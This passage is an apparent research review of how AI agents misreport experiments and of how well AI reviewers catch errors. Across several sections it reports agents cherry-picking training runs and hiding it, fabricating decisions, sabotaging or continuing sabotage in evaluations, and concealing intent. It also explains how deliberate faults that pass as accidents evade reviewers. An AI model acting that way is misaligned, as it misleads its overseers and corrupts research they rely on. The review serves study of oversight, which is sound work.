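The agents made less use of criticism of their whole approach. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. One AI reviewer pointed out that the failure of six signals did not establish that no signal would work. The agents usually responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of designing a better experiment. The human reviewers found the resulting papers hard to read, and David Africa wrote that the hedging often obscured "what was actually done and found".

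The study covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the problem. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in different agent software produced nearly all the same failures, so the results do not seem to depend on one model. The study did not count coding bugs, so its evidence about reasoning does not show how often the agents' code was wrong.

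### Write-ups that overstate the result

An agent can also run its experiments correctly but describe them misleadingly in its paper. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a method for training language models. Owen and Bye compared the results with a recent method by human researchers, which neither agent had seen, in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

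On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but it also made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after allowing for the extra time and leaving out gains from breaking the task's rules. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement.

Both write-ups looked better than this because the agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which can make luck look like progress. Both agents recognized the problem in their recorded reasoning. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's did not mention them.

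Correct code could reproduce each of these runs, and rerunning the winning one with the same random seed might give the same inflated score. A reviewer would have to run it with new seeds, or count the attempts in the logs, to see that the score was partly luck.

Both agents also presented existing ideas as new and described their methods at length without making clear how little those methods achieved. Later models that had probably seen the human method in training did something similar. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, but did not say so. A correct score does not rule out these errors, because they concern what the agent says caused the improvement or where it says the idea came from.

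Owen and Bye tested agents on a single problem, so their results don't show how often agents overstate their findings. Other evidence suggests that agents misreport results on other tasks too. R&D World reports that OpenAI, in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, acknowledges cases of the model "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

Agents also overstate their work in everyday programming. Researchers had a language model screen 8,600 real coding sessions for cases in which an agent made its work look materially better than the evidence supported. Severe cases, which were either flagrant or had serious consequences, occurred in about 1.8% of sessions. One agent made up a dozen decisions and attributed them to the user. Milder cases included an agent reporting that it had checked a feature it had no way to see.

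This figure comes mostly from software development, and it depends on an AI judge that the researchers designed to avoid false alarms in severe cases. They found omissions harder to detect than false statements. The judge can check an agent's claim that a test passed by looking for the test's output, but it has to search the whole session to establish that the agent skipped a required review.

### Mistakes and deliberate changes

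Owen and Bye could read their agents' reasoning but could not tell whether the agents were cheating on purpose, confused, or inconsistent. A wrong result is wrong whatever the cause, but the cause matters a great deal in deciding how much to trust a review that finds nothing.

Accidental bugs can occur anywhere, including in places that reviewers check carefully, and some produce absurd results that reveal them. An author who wants to change a result can choose a bug that looks ordinary and has a plausible effect.

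Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of one type of fault and 10% of another. If accidental faults are evenly divided between the two types, the reviewer catches 50% of them. But if the author knows the reviewer's habits and always chooses the second type, the reviewer catches only 10%. A detection rate measured on accidental faults is an average over many types. The rate for deliberate faults may be close to the lowest rate for any type, and adding a second reviewer with the same habits raises it little.

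Logs are less useful for catching deliberate errors than honest mistakes, which an agent has no reason to leave out of the record. Luo and colleagues caution that their methods may not detect failures that never appear in the logs, or misuse by a system that adapts to the checks.

Intent is also hard to prove from the fault alone, because a careless author could have written the same line. A reviewer would need other evidence, such as a stated plan or a pattern of faults that all favour the same conclusion. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic met this problem when they tested models they had trained to sabotage the company's work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, they had an AI grader look for any flaw that might indicate sabotage, and it found some in the work of ordinary models too. When they restricted the search to actions that no mistake could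 explain, the grader found none by the ordinary models.

The stricter standard for judging a fault deliberate avoids false accusations, but it misses every deliberate fault that could pass for an accident. A reviewer who only needs to know whether a result is right is safer correcting any fault that could affect the conclusion and rerunning the experiment, whatever the cause. Signs of intent are a reason to check other experiments by the same person or agent, whereas one accidental mistake is little evidence about the rest of their work.

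### How often models sabotage research in tests

Several developers and government researchers have measured how often models sabotage work on purpose. They usually use simulated jobs, in which one language model plays the user and invents the output of the computer's tools while the model under test does the work.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, used this approach at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They cast Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5 as research assistants inside an AI company. The tasks included producing training data, summarizing experiments and choosing programs to monitor other models. Each task gave the model chances to do the work badly in ways that might suit its own values. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, whether it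 threatened to replace the model, and whether the model worked alone or with a user.

None of the sessions contained confirmed sabotage. An AI grader flagged some of them, but people read a subset of the flagged sessions and found only false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused tasks openly, for example when the research would reduce a model's autonomy. Open refusals can delay research, but they do not leave hidden faults in the results.

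Kirk, Souly and colleagues tested four later Claude models in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* and again found no case of a model starting sabotage on its own. But all four sometimes completed only part of a task, which is hard to judge because unfinished work may reflect difficulty, reluctance or intent to sabotage.

In a second test, they placed each model partway through a session in which earlier actions had begun to undermine the research. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 Preview in none. In most of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its output did not match its reasoning, which suggests that it was concealing what it was doing. These rates do not measure how often the models would start sabotage themselves.

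Google DeepMind's evaluation found somewhat more misbehaviour. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) put Gemini models into 17 simulated jobs that gave them an incentive to sabotage, and the models misbehaved in about 2–3% of sessions. The rate rose to as much as 8% with a simulator that tried to provoke bad behaviour, according to *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, the team's account of the work.

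| Evaluation | Situation | Rate of sabotage or other misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Opportunity to sabotage research | None confirmed |
| Kirk and colleagues | Opportunity to sabotage safety research | None |
| Kirk and colleagues | Sabotage already under way | 0–7%, depending on the model |
| Lindner and colleagues | Incentive to sabotage | About 2–3% |

The scenarios and definitions differ, so the table does not show that one company's models are more trustworthy than another's. Lindner and colleagues attribute many of their cases to overeagerness, in which a model pursues its goal too hard or plays along with a dramatic story.

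### The effect of realism

Small changes to a scenario can eliminate most of the misbehaviour. In one of the Gram scenarios, a Gemini model had to summarize a budget that recommended replacing the model. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) cut the rate of sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. More generally, Lindner and colleagues found that the rate tended to fall close to zero in realistic settings without nudges to misbehave.

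The original rate may have been mostly a product of the test. In a discussion of the results, one of the researchers argued that a model that misbehaves because of a few words is still a problem, since people cannot avoid every such phrase in real use. Both can be true. The lower rate is probably the better estimate for ordinary work, while the higher one shows what an unusual instruction might trigger.

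Unrealistic tests can also make a model look safer than it is, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. In the scenarios of Souly and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 36.3% with it, compared with 12.7% and 17.1% for the early Opus 4.5. But suspicion sometimes led Gemini models to misbehave, because they concluded that the test was measuring their ability to deceive and that they should pass it.

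Souly and colleagues tried to make their simulations more convincing by copying the tools and instructions of a real coding assistant. They showed the models pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was the test. On ordinary tasks, the best model was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models told the two apart more easily in the sabotage scenarios. Simulating the computer better may not solve this, because the task itself can look suspicious.

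A result of zero is hard to interpret when the model may suspect a test. Kirk and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 Preview, the model that never continued the sabotage, raised the possibility of a test notably often. Even with perfectly realistic tests, finding no cases doesn't rule out rare sabotage. A model that sabotages 1% of tasks has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of showing no sabotage in 300 independent tests.

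### Looking for a saboteur across many tasks

When a single fault is ambiguous, researchers can look for a pattern in the model's other work. Treutlein and colleagues tested this by training three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic, but not to evade the audit, and mixing them with two versions that had no sabotage training. An automated auditor used around 700 starting instructions to produce about 2,100 simulated sessions for each model. A human researcher then had two hours to identify which models had been trained to sabotage.

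The researcher classified all five models correctly, with more than 97% confidence that each saboteur was one and less than 50% for each ordinary model. The automated auditor's overall reports and scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had almost always recognized the sabotage in its summaries of individual sessions, but it did not include this evidence in the overall report, and the average scores did not stand out either. The researcher found most of the sabotage by reading the sessions with the highest scores for worrying behaviour.

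Averages are a poor way to find rare events. Suppose 20 of 2,000 sessions contain clear sabotage and score 10 on a scale of concern, while the rest score 3. The average is 3.07, almost the same as for a model with no sabotage, but sorting the sessions by score puts those 20 at the top. The ordinary models in this audit also behaved more erratically than the publicly released Claude models, which made the averages even less useful. The automated scores would have been enough to identify all three sabotaging models if the comparison had been with the public version of Sonnet 4.5.

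The audit worked because some sessions contained obviously deliberate sabotage, and in some the model stated its aim. Treutlein and colleagues did not test a model that made only the kinds of mistakes an honest programmer makes. Such a model would leave no obviously deliberate sabotage at the top of the list.

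## How well AI reviewers find errors that matter

AI reviewers now recognize almost every faulty program when the program is short and has an exact specification. They are much less reliable when the code works as intended but the experiment cannot support its conclusion. Many of the problems they report are not real. They have improved quickly, so older results are a poor guide to current models. In the 2024 reproduction experiment, for example, the teams that left the work to ChatGPT found only about 7% of the known errors.

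### Three ways to set up an AI reviewer

The simplest set-up is open-ended criticism. The model receives the code, a description of the task, and an instruction to point out any problems. It returns a list of comments, each attached to a quoted line, and a person decides which are right. The model can find a fault nobody anticipated, but nothing limits the length of its list. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, found that longer lists were more likely to include a given bug, but also to include invented bugs and trivial complaints.

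Samsonau's tool instead sends the code to a model separately for each known type of fault, with one narrow question about that fault, and collects every "yes". For scaling, the question is whether the code calculates figures such as the mean from data that include test samples. The question also lists things that are not bugs, such as figures loaded from a settings file. The answers are easy to check, but the tool can't find a fault for which nobody wrote a question.

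An agent can open files and run commands, so it can look beyond the code it starts with. If it finds a scaling function, it can search the other files for the line that splits the data, then run the program to check which step comes first. It can also write and run a small test. This takes more time and computing power, but it settles some questions that a model couldn't settle from a single file. Luo and colleagues found that adding logs and code to the paper also helps reviewers that don't run anything.

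### CriticGPT

CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticize code, was a prominent open-ended reviewer in 2024. To test it, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. OpenAI also gave the contractors access to an AI critic and asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The planted bugs were therefore harder to find than ChatGPT's usual mistakes.

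Contractors from the same pool then reviewed code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, typically spent about 50 minutes on each example, and could run the code. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than these reviewers, though the paper shows the shares only in a chart. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and also to their limited knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. They think some people could have beaten the models.

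CriticGPT had an advantage in this test, because most of its training examples also contained planted bugs. When the code contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred the model's review to a person's 63% of the time. This is limited evidence that the model finds bugs better, because the raters also considered style and usefulness, and a contractor had already noticed each of these mistakes.

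Both models invented bugs and raised trivial complaints far more often than people did, although CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, contractors looked at the answer again, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem made the answer substantially worse. Without CriticGPT, a second contractor rated such answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time.

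OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* examined joint reviews, which contractors wrote starting from CriticGPT's comments. The contractors often deleted some of these comments but less often added their own. The joint reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and contained fewer invented ones, though still more than reviews by people alone. Raters preferred the joint reviews to an unassisted person's more than 60% of the time.

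The code in these experiments was usually short, and the model could not look at other files. McAleese and colleagues did not test bugs spread over many lines, which are common in research code.

### Reviewers that run code

OpenAI has since replaced CriticGPT with an agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT was built for simpler tasks and did not suit everyday use. They tested its successors on recent changes to popular open-source projects, and people judged the comments. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole project and the ability to run code, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Special training improved the results further. Nobody knows how many bugs these changes contained, so the comparison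 does not give a detection rate.

Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted a somewhat lower detection rate in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. In their view, a comment is worth making if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost. Let *p* be the chance that the comment is right, *S* the time it saves if it is, *V* the time needed to check it, and *F* the extra cost of a false alarm. The expected gain is

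$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

which is positive when *p* is greater than (*V* + *F*)/(*S* + *F*). Suppose that checking a comment takes ten minutes and a false alarm costs another five. If a real bug would waste an hour, the comment is worth making when it has at least a 23% chance of being right. If the bug would reverse a result and waste 40 hours of further research, a chance of 0.6% is enough.

Reviewers of experiments should therefore tolerate many more false alarms than reviewers of everyday software, but people's patience limits how many. If only 0.6% of comments identify a real bug, someone would have to check about 160 to find one, and few people would still be reading carefully by the end. A reviewer tuned for everyday programming may also leave out uncertain warnings that a researcher would want.

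By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external code changes a day. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. These two rates are only a rough guide to precision, because an author may accept a trivial suggestion or ignore a correct warning.

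The reviewer may also be worse at checking AI-written code. Trębacz and colleagues tested it on problems in OpenAI's code that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. It found a larger share of the problems in human-written code than in code by Codex, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less time to reason. The reviewer and Codex use the same underlying model, so they may miss the same problems, but the two sets of problems may also have differed in difficulty. The measured detection rates are probably too high for both kinds of code, because the test left out every bug that the earlier AI reviewer missed.

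### Narrow questions about research code

Samsonau's tool, *scicode-lint*, looks specifically for mistakes in scientific code. A large model writes the questions in advance, and a small model that runs on a single graphics card answers them. The tool was right 97.7% of the time on its own test files, but its results on other code were much less impressive:

| Code | Judge of the flags | Precision | Detection rate |
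|---|---|---|---|
| 50 short programs with planted bugs | An AI model | 58% | 85% |
| 38 published papers, also used to improve the questions | An AI model | 62% | Unknown |
| 35 other published papers | An AI model | 54% | Unknown |
| Public notebooks, leakage from preprocessing | People | 65% | 100% |
| Public notebooks, repeated use of test data | People | 80% | 18% |

The notebooks are data-analysis programs from the website Kaggle that people had already labelled for three kinds of data leakage. The tool found every case of preprocessing leakage, which includes scaling the data before splitting it. It found only 18% of the cases in which the code used the same test data repeatedly, for instance to choose between models, and none of the cases in which the training and test data overlapped.

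The tool is best at finding early scaling, the kind of leakage that usually matters least. In the comparisons by Roth and Sharma, early scaling did far less damage than choosing a model by its test scores or reusing test rows. The tool may find early scaling more easily because a few lines can reveal it, while repeated use of the test data may only become apparent from the whole notebook.

The pattern is similar when flags from the 38 published papers are sorted by severity. The tool raised 137 flags, and the judge confirmed 85. Only 21 flags concerned the most serious types of mistake, such as data leakage, and the judge confirmed five of these, a precision of 24%. Most of the confirmed flags were for less serious matters, such as slow loops or settings that make a run hard to repeat, which may be worth fixing but are unlikely to reverse a conclusion.

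The tool did worse on real code than on test files partly because each mistake is rare and real programs vary. Samsonau tested only files that contain a complete analysis. Without that restriction, the drop would have been larger, because the tool raised many false alarms when it saw fragments of a larger program out of context. Only 13% of the eligible files from the 38 papers contained a complete analysis, so the published precision doesn't apply to projects that spread an experiment over several files.

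Samsonau revised the questions over three rounds by studying the false alarms, and precision on the 38 papers rose from 20% to 62%. False alarms fell from 408 to 45, but confirmed flags also fell by about a quarter, from 116 to 85. Because the questions were tuned on these papers, the 54% precision on the other papers is a fairer estimate for new code.

Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged the tool's findings for all the published code. It saw the flagged code and the tool's explanation, but not the original question. A plausible explanation could have persuaded it to accept a false alarm, and it could also have rejected a real bug. Precision for preprocessing leakage was similar on the human-labelled notebooks, at 65%. This is mildly reassuring, but those notebooks cover only a few of the 66 types of mistake.

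For some kinds of leakage, a language model may not be the best tool. Samsonau cites a program by Drobnjaković and colleagues that uses fixed rules to trace data through the code and reached 93% precision. Such programs are harder to extend to new types of mistake.

### Short programs with a right answer

AI reviewers do best when a test can show whether the code is right. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) collected 650 programming-competition problems and had GPT-4 introduce a subtle bug into a correct solution to each. They kept only bugs that made the program fail its tests. Half of the final set is faulty programs whose bugs GPT-4 missed in review, and the other half is correct solutions to other problems.

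Human experts recognized 97.8% of the faulty programs and wrongly rejected only 0.9% of the correct ones. This is far better than in most code-review experiments, where people usually find about 50% of faults, but the task was easier. The experts judged one program at a time, half of the programs were faulty, and anyone who called a program faulty had to supply an input on which it fails. They only had to recognize that a program was wrong, not find every fault in it.

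*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, and the best one did about as well as the experts. Its score implies about 12 wrong verdicts on 633 programs, counting missed bugs and false alarms. The problems had been public since 2021, so the models may have seen correct solutions during training. Even so, current models are very good at this kind of review.

Explaining what is wrong is harder. Recchia and colleagues also asked models and human experts to identify the flaws in written arguments about whether each program was correct. When an argument reached the wrong verdict, the best model identified the flaw in 76.8% of cases and human experts in 59.6%. When the verdict was right but the reasoning was faulty, the rates fell to 40.1% and 26.4%. An AI model judged whether each explanation matched an expert's, so some apparent failures may be differences in wording.

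If a reviewer gives a faulty reason for an error, the author may change the wrong line. If the result then changes, the author may believe they have fixed the bug.

### Badly designed experiments

Code can do exactly what its author intended and still test the wrong thing. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice this, using 1,858 pairs of experiment plans built from papers that major machine-learning conferences had selected for special presentation. In each pair, one plan describes the published experiment, and the other is a copy that an AI model has edited to introduce a flaw, typically changing about 2% of the text.

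The most common flaw, in 20.5% of pairs, is a comparison that changes something besides the intended factor. Other plans tune one method more than the other or use a measure that doesn't fit the claim. Data leakage accounts for only 2.8%. Many of these flaws resemble the weak baselines that can reverse a result even when the code has no bugs.

Each model saw every pair of plans twice, once in each order, and got credit only if it chose the sounder plan both times. Random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer some pairs. It scored 79.6% on the pairs it answered, or 73.5% if the ones it declined count as errors.

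The order in which the two plans appeared had a large effect. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly about 66% of the time when each order was counted separately, but it chose correctly in both orders for only 43% of pairs. In one example, a model objected to a plan's exclusion of failed cases from the results, then praised the same exclusion when the order was reversed.

Reviewers in real research rarely have a sound version of the plan for comparison, so Ebadian and colleagues also asked the models to score each plan separately from 0 to 100. Opus 5 gave the sound plan the higher average score in 68.8% of 1,000 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. This isn't a detection rate, because scores of 82 for the sound plan and 81 for the flawed one count as a success, even though a reviewer with those scores would probably approve both plans. The experiment also doesn't provide a false-alarm rate.

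Some of the apparent mistakes come from the test itself. Reviewers with graduate training in machine learning checked a sample of the pairs, and Ebadian and colleagues estimate from this that 86% of the flaws are real and serious enough to matter. In many of the other cases, the changed plan was a reasonable alternative. The researchers had also removed pairs that were easy for several models, which lowers the scores. But real plans may be harder to review, because they may have several interacting flaws. The reviewers in the sample check knew that one plan in each pair had been changed, so their answers do not show whether people would do better than the models.

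The models often identified the flaw but did not treat it as decisive. Some chose the flawed plan because it gave more detail or followed common practice. On a set of 896 harder pairs, two strong models did better when told that one plan contained a flaw, and better still when also told the type of flaw.

This favors narrow questions, but a reviewer does not know in advance which type of flaw to look for. Ebadian and colleagues sort the flaws into eight types. If a reviewer asked about each type in turn, and each question had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 34% of sound plans (1 − 0.95⁸) would receive at least one false alarm.

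### Decisions missing from the document

A reviewer can't detect some errors without knowing what the authors agreed to do. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, tested this with 47 design documents, which describe what a program should do before anyone writes it. One AI agent planted nine defects in each document, and another invented a conversation in which a developer and an AI system agreed on the design.

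Three of the nine planted defects were omitted decisions. One, for example, left out the decision that the program should not write recorded events to disk during tests. Three more contradicted something stated only in the conversation, such as a five-minute time limit where the developer had asked for 60 seconds. The last three were visible in the document itself, such as a claim of ten events above a list of twelve.

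The same Claude Opus model reviewed every document three times with the conversation and three times without it:

| Type of defect | Detected with the conversation | Detected without it |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted decision | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| Conflict with the conversation | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| Visible in the document | 87.5% | 88.4% |

The 0.2% results from the design, because Farrag discarded conflicts that a reviewer could detect from the document alone. The figures for omitted decisions are more informative. A document often contains clues to what is missing. For example, if it requires the program to record events, a careful reader may ask what happens during tests. But rereading adds little if there are no clues. Without the conversation, the model found 79 of the 141 omitted decisions in all three reviews and 43 in none.

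Farrag also tested a Google tool that reviews a document in five stages and combines the findings. Without the conversation, it found 44.9% of all the planted defects, compared with 50.4% for a single review, and took about five times as long.

The single reviews without the conversation contained 23 findings on average, and about 18 of them did not match any planted defect. Some of those 18 may be real problems that were already in the documents, but nobody checked, so precision could be anywhere from about 20% to 100%. AI models also judged whether each finding matched a defect. In artificial checks, they accepted only 26 of 2,256 matches to defects that did not exist, but Farrag did not compare their judgments with those of independent humans.

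When a research agent runs an experiment, the closest equivalent to the conversation is the agent's instructions and the discussion around them. If a researcher asked for the full dataset and the agent used only part of it, the code may look fine to a reviewer who hasn't seen the instructions. The conversations in Farrag's experiment stated every omitted decision explicitly, but if nobody thought of a necessary control experiment, it will be missing from the instructions and discussion as well as the code. The reviewer will then have to know that the experiment needs one.

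### Errors in published papers

AI reviewers have become much better at finding mathematical errors in papers since 2025, when they were poor at finding errors of any kind. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its reports, about one in 16, matched a known error. Son and colleagues counted all the other reports as false, although a few may have been real errors that nobody had noticed.

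A single run of o3 found 18.4% of the errors by a slightly different measure, and four runs together found 37.8%. Four runs would have found 56% (1 − 0.816⁴) if all the errors had been equally difficult and the runs independent. Some errors were therefore much harder for the model than others, and running it again is a poor way to find the harder ones.

The newest results come from *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026), which used 29 selected errors in equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer-science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) in a single attempt, and Google's tool, which uses the same model, found 26 (89.7%). The tool divides a paper into sections, uses more computing power on the difficult ones, and has a separate agent check each section with access to the whole paper. A final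 agent combines the reports and uses web searches to remove mistakes from them.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 21.1% for o3, which covers all of SPOT. Son and colleagues also required a report to locate the error, while Jayaram and colleagues accepted any logically equivalent description. But Gemini alone and Google's tool can be compared fairly, because both reviewed the same papers under the same rules. Their results show that a better process can find many errors that a single attempt misses, although Google's did far more work on each paper.

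Jayaram and colleagues do not report how often the tool raised false alarms on SPOT. The best evidence on false alarms comes from two conferences where authors could use an earlier version of the tool before submitting a paper. At ICML, a machine-learning conference, 733 authors answered a survey, and 64.8% of them found the tool's feedback mostly or entirely factual. It had found a significant gap in the theory for 35.4% of respondents, and 31% ran new experiments because of its review. Across the two conferences, the tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions, but only 857 authors answered the survey, and those who found it useful may have been more likely to reply.

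SPOT provides little evidence about whether AI reviewers can find bugs that change an experiment's result. Only two of its 91 errors concern experimental set-up, and Son and colleagues excluded errors that readers could detect only with code or outside data. A model that finds 90% of the errors in proofs may still miss most bugs in experiments.

A paper sometimes contains enough evidence to reveal a flaw in its experiment. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), several models identified data leakage in a published paper on recognizing gestures for drone rescue, using its description of the tests, its learning curves and its reported scores. This is more encouraging than the result from Luo and colleagues, whose AI reviewer detected leakage no better than chance when it had only the paper. However, the study used only one paper, which did have the flaw, so a model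 that reported leakage in every paper would also have passed.

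## What happens when people review with AI help

With most AI reviewers, a person decides which findings to act on. In the best-known controlled experiment on code review, developers who started from an AI's review found no more of the planted issues than developers who had no help. That result is unexpected if people and AI notice different faults, because the two together should then find more than either does alone.

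### An experiment with 29 developers

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, collected 72 reviews from 29 developers with an average of 11.4 years of programming experience. The developers reviewed 12 small Java or Python programs, such as a stopwatch and a tic-tac-toe game. The programs were 75 to 528 lines long, and the researchers had planted 48 issues in them.

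The study had three conditions, with 24 reviews in each. Some developers worked without help. Others started from a review by ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, and could keep, change or delete its comments. The rest started from a review that described every planted issue and nothing else. The researchers wrote this review, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers that it was automatic.

| | No help | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
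|---|---|---|---|
| Typical share of planted issues reported | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average number of issues reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, so the developers who started from them added very few. They kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised, which made their reviews longer but not much more useful. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the extra ones found by unassisted developers 1.8, and ChatGPT's extra ones 1.6. ChatGPT also missed some serious bugs, such as one that made a program convert numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16.

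The differences in time and confidence could be due to chance, so there is no evidence that either kind of help saved time. The main result is also imprecise. In the researchers' statistical model, ChatGPT's review barely changed the odds of finding an issue, but the 95% confidence interval implied by the standard error runs from about half the odds to about twice. The experiment therefore can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

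Only about 14 of the 48 planted issues were faults in what the program does. The other 34 or so were maintenance problems, such as duplicated code or a misleading comment. The 50% therefore doesn't measure how often reviewers catch bugs that change results.

### Why the AI's list added so little

An AI's list of problems influences where people look. With ChatGPT's review, the developers commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 without help, although each review covered about as many lines either way. Developers who had the same list tended to comment on the same places. This makes a second reviewer less valuable, because two people who start from the same list are likely to miss the same faults.

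Pointing out one bug doesn't always make reviewers miss others. In the experiment by Spadini and colleagues, people who saw an earlier reviewer's comment about a bug found more bugs of the same type and no fewer of the others. The difference from a full review may be that a single comment shows people what kind of bug to look for, while the review looks like finished work.

People may also assume a line is fine because the AI did not comment on it. Tufano and colleagues did not ask the developers about this, but a newer experiment found something similar with automatic checks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent bug but passed the checks that came with the task. Participants had been told beforehand that these checks covered only basic functions,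 yet they fixed the bug in only 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in their work 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the bug and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of that gap is the time it takes to repair the code. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the bugs and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

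A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent bugs when the checks had failed on the previous task. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only one of 11. These numbers are small, and the 11 cases come from six people.

Warnings and rewards may not be enough to get reviewers to catch an AI's mistakes. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), business professionals struggled to find serious flaws in an AI's data analyses, even though the researchers had warned them that it often made mistakes and paid them for finding some. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports that people checked an AI's answers about documents faster when they had an AI-written explanation, but were worse at noticing wrong answers.

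Checking the AI's claims also takes time. Developers with the complete review spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, even though every comment they received was correct. Those who started without a review spent an average of 12 minutes. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), people reviewing AI-made video advertisements took a median of 4.1 minutes with an AI's findings and 2.9 minutes without them.

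The extra time may be worthwhile. One of the video reviewers judged the same advertisements with and without the AI's findings. Without them, the share of scenes in which this person marked the product as wrong fell from 25% to 12% as the work went on. With them, it stayed between 50% and 61%. The AI may have kept the reviewer alert, but it may also have persuaded the reviewer to mark scenes that were fine.

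### Would a better AI review help?

The results with the complete review suggest that a good enough AI would raise the number of faults found, even if people added nothing of their own. Let *m* be the share of faults that the AI finds, *k* the share of those that the person keeps, and *h* the share of the remaining faults that the person finds. The share that ends up in the final review is

$$mk + (1-m)h$$

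With ChatGPT's reviews, *m* was 0.42 and the total was about 0.50. The developers therefore found only 14% of the issues ChatGPT missed if they kept all of its correct findings, or about 22% if they kept 89% of them. Developers without help found 50% of all the planted issues. This comparison is rough, partly because it mixes averages with medians and because the issues ChatGPT missed may have been harder for people too.

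AI reviewers now find many more errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best system caught 71. If an AI found 71% of the faults in a program and the person found 14% of the rest, the final review would contain 75% of them, well above the 50% that people found alone. If the person searched as thoroughly as someone without a list and found half of the rest, the total would be 86%. A better AI can therefore make up for people reading less carefully, but this still lowers the total by about ten points.

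The complete review is a weak test of this argument because it contained no false alarms and left no planted issue for the developers to find. It shows that people accept correct findings, but not whether they would reject wrong ones or notice a single serious bug missing from an otherwise excellent list. The faults that AI reviewers miss may also be alike. Together, the systems Litvak tested caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they all missed were omissions, so adding more AI reviewers would not necessarily have caught them.

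*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who check whether a court file meets the requirements for ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. With an AI assistant, their accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher and they worked 24% to 34% faster. But these reviewers had a fixed list of requirements and could look up the assistant's citations, whereas a code reviewer has no complete list of possible bugs, and an AI can't cite a line that is missing. The nearest equivalent to the fixed list is a set of narrow questions like those in Samsonau's tool.

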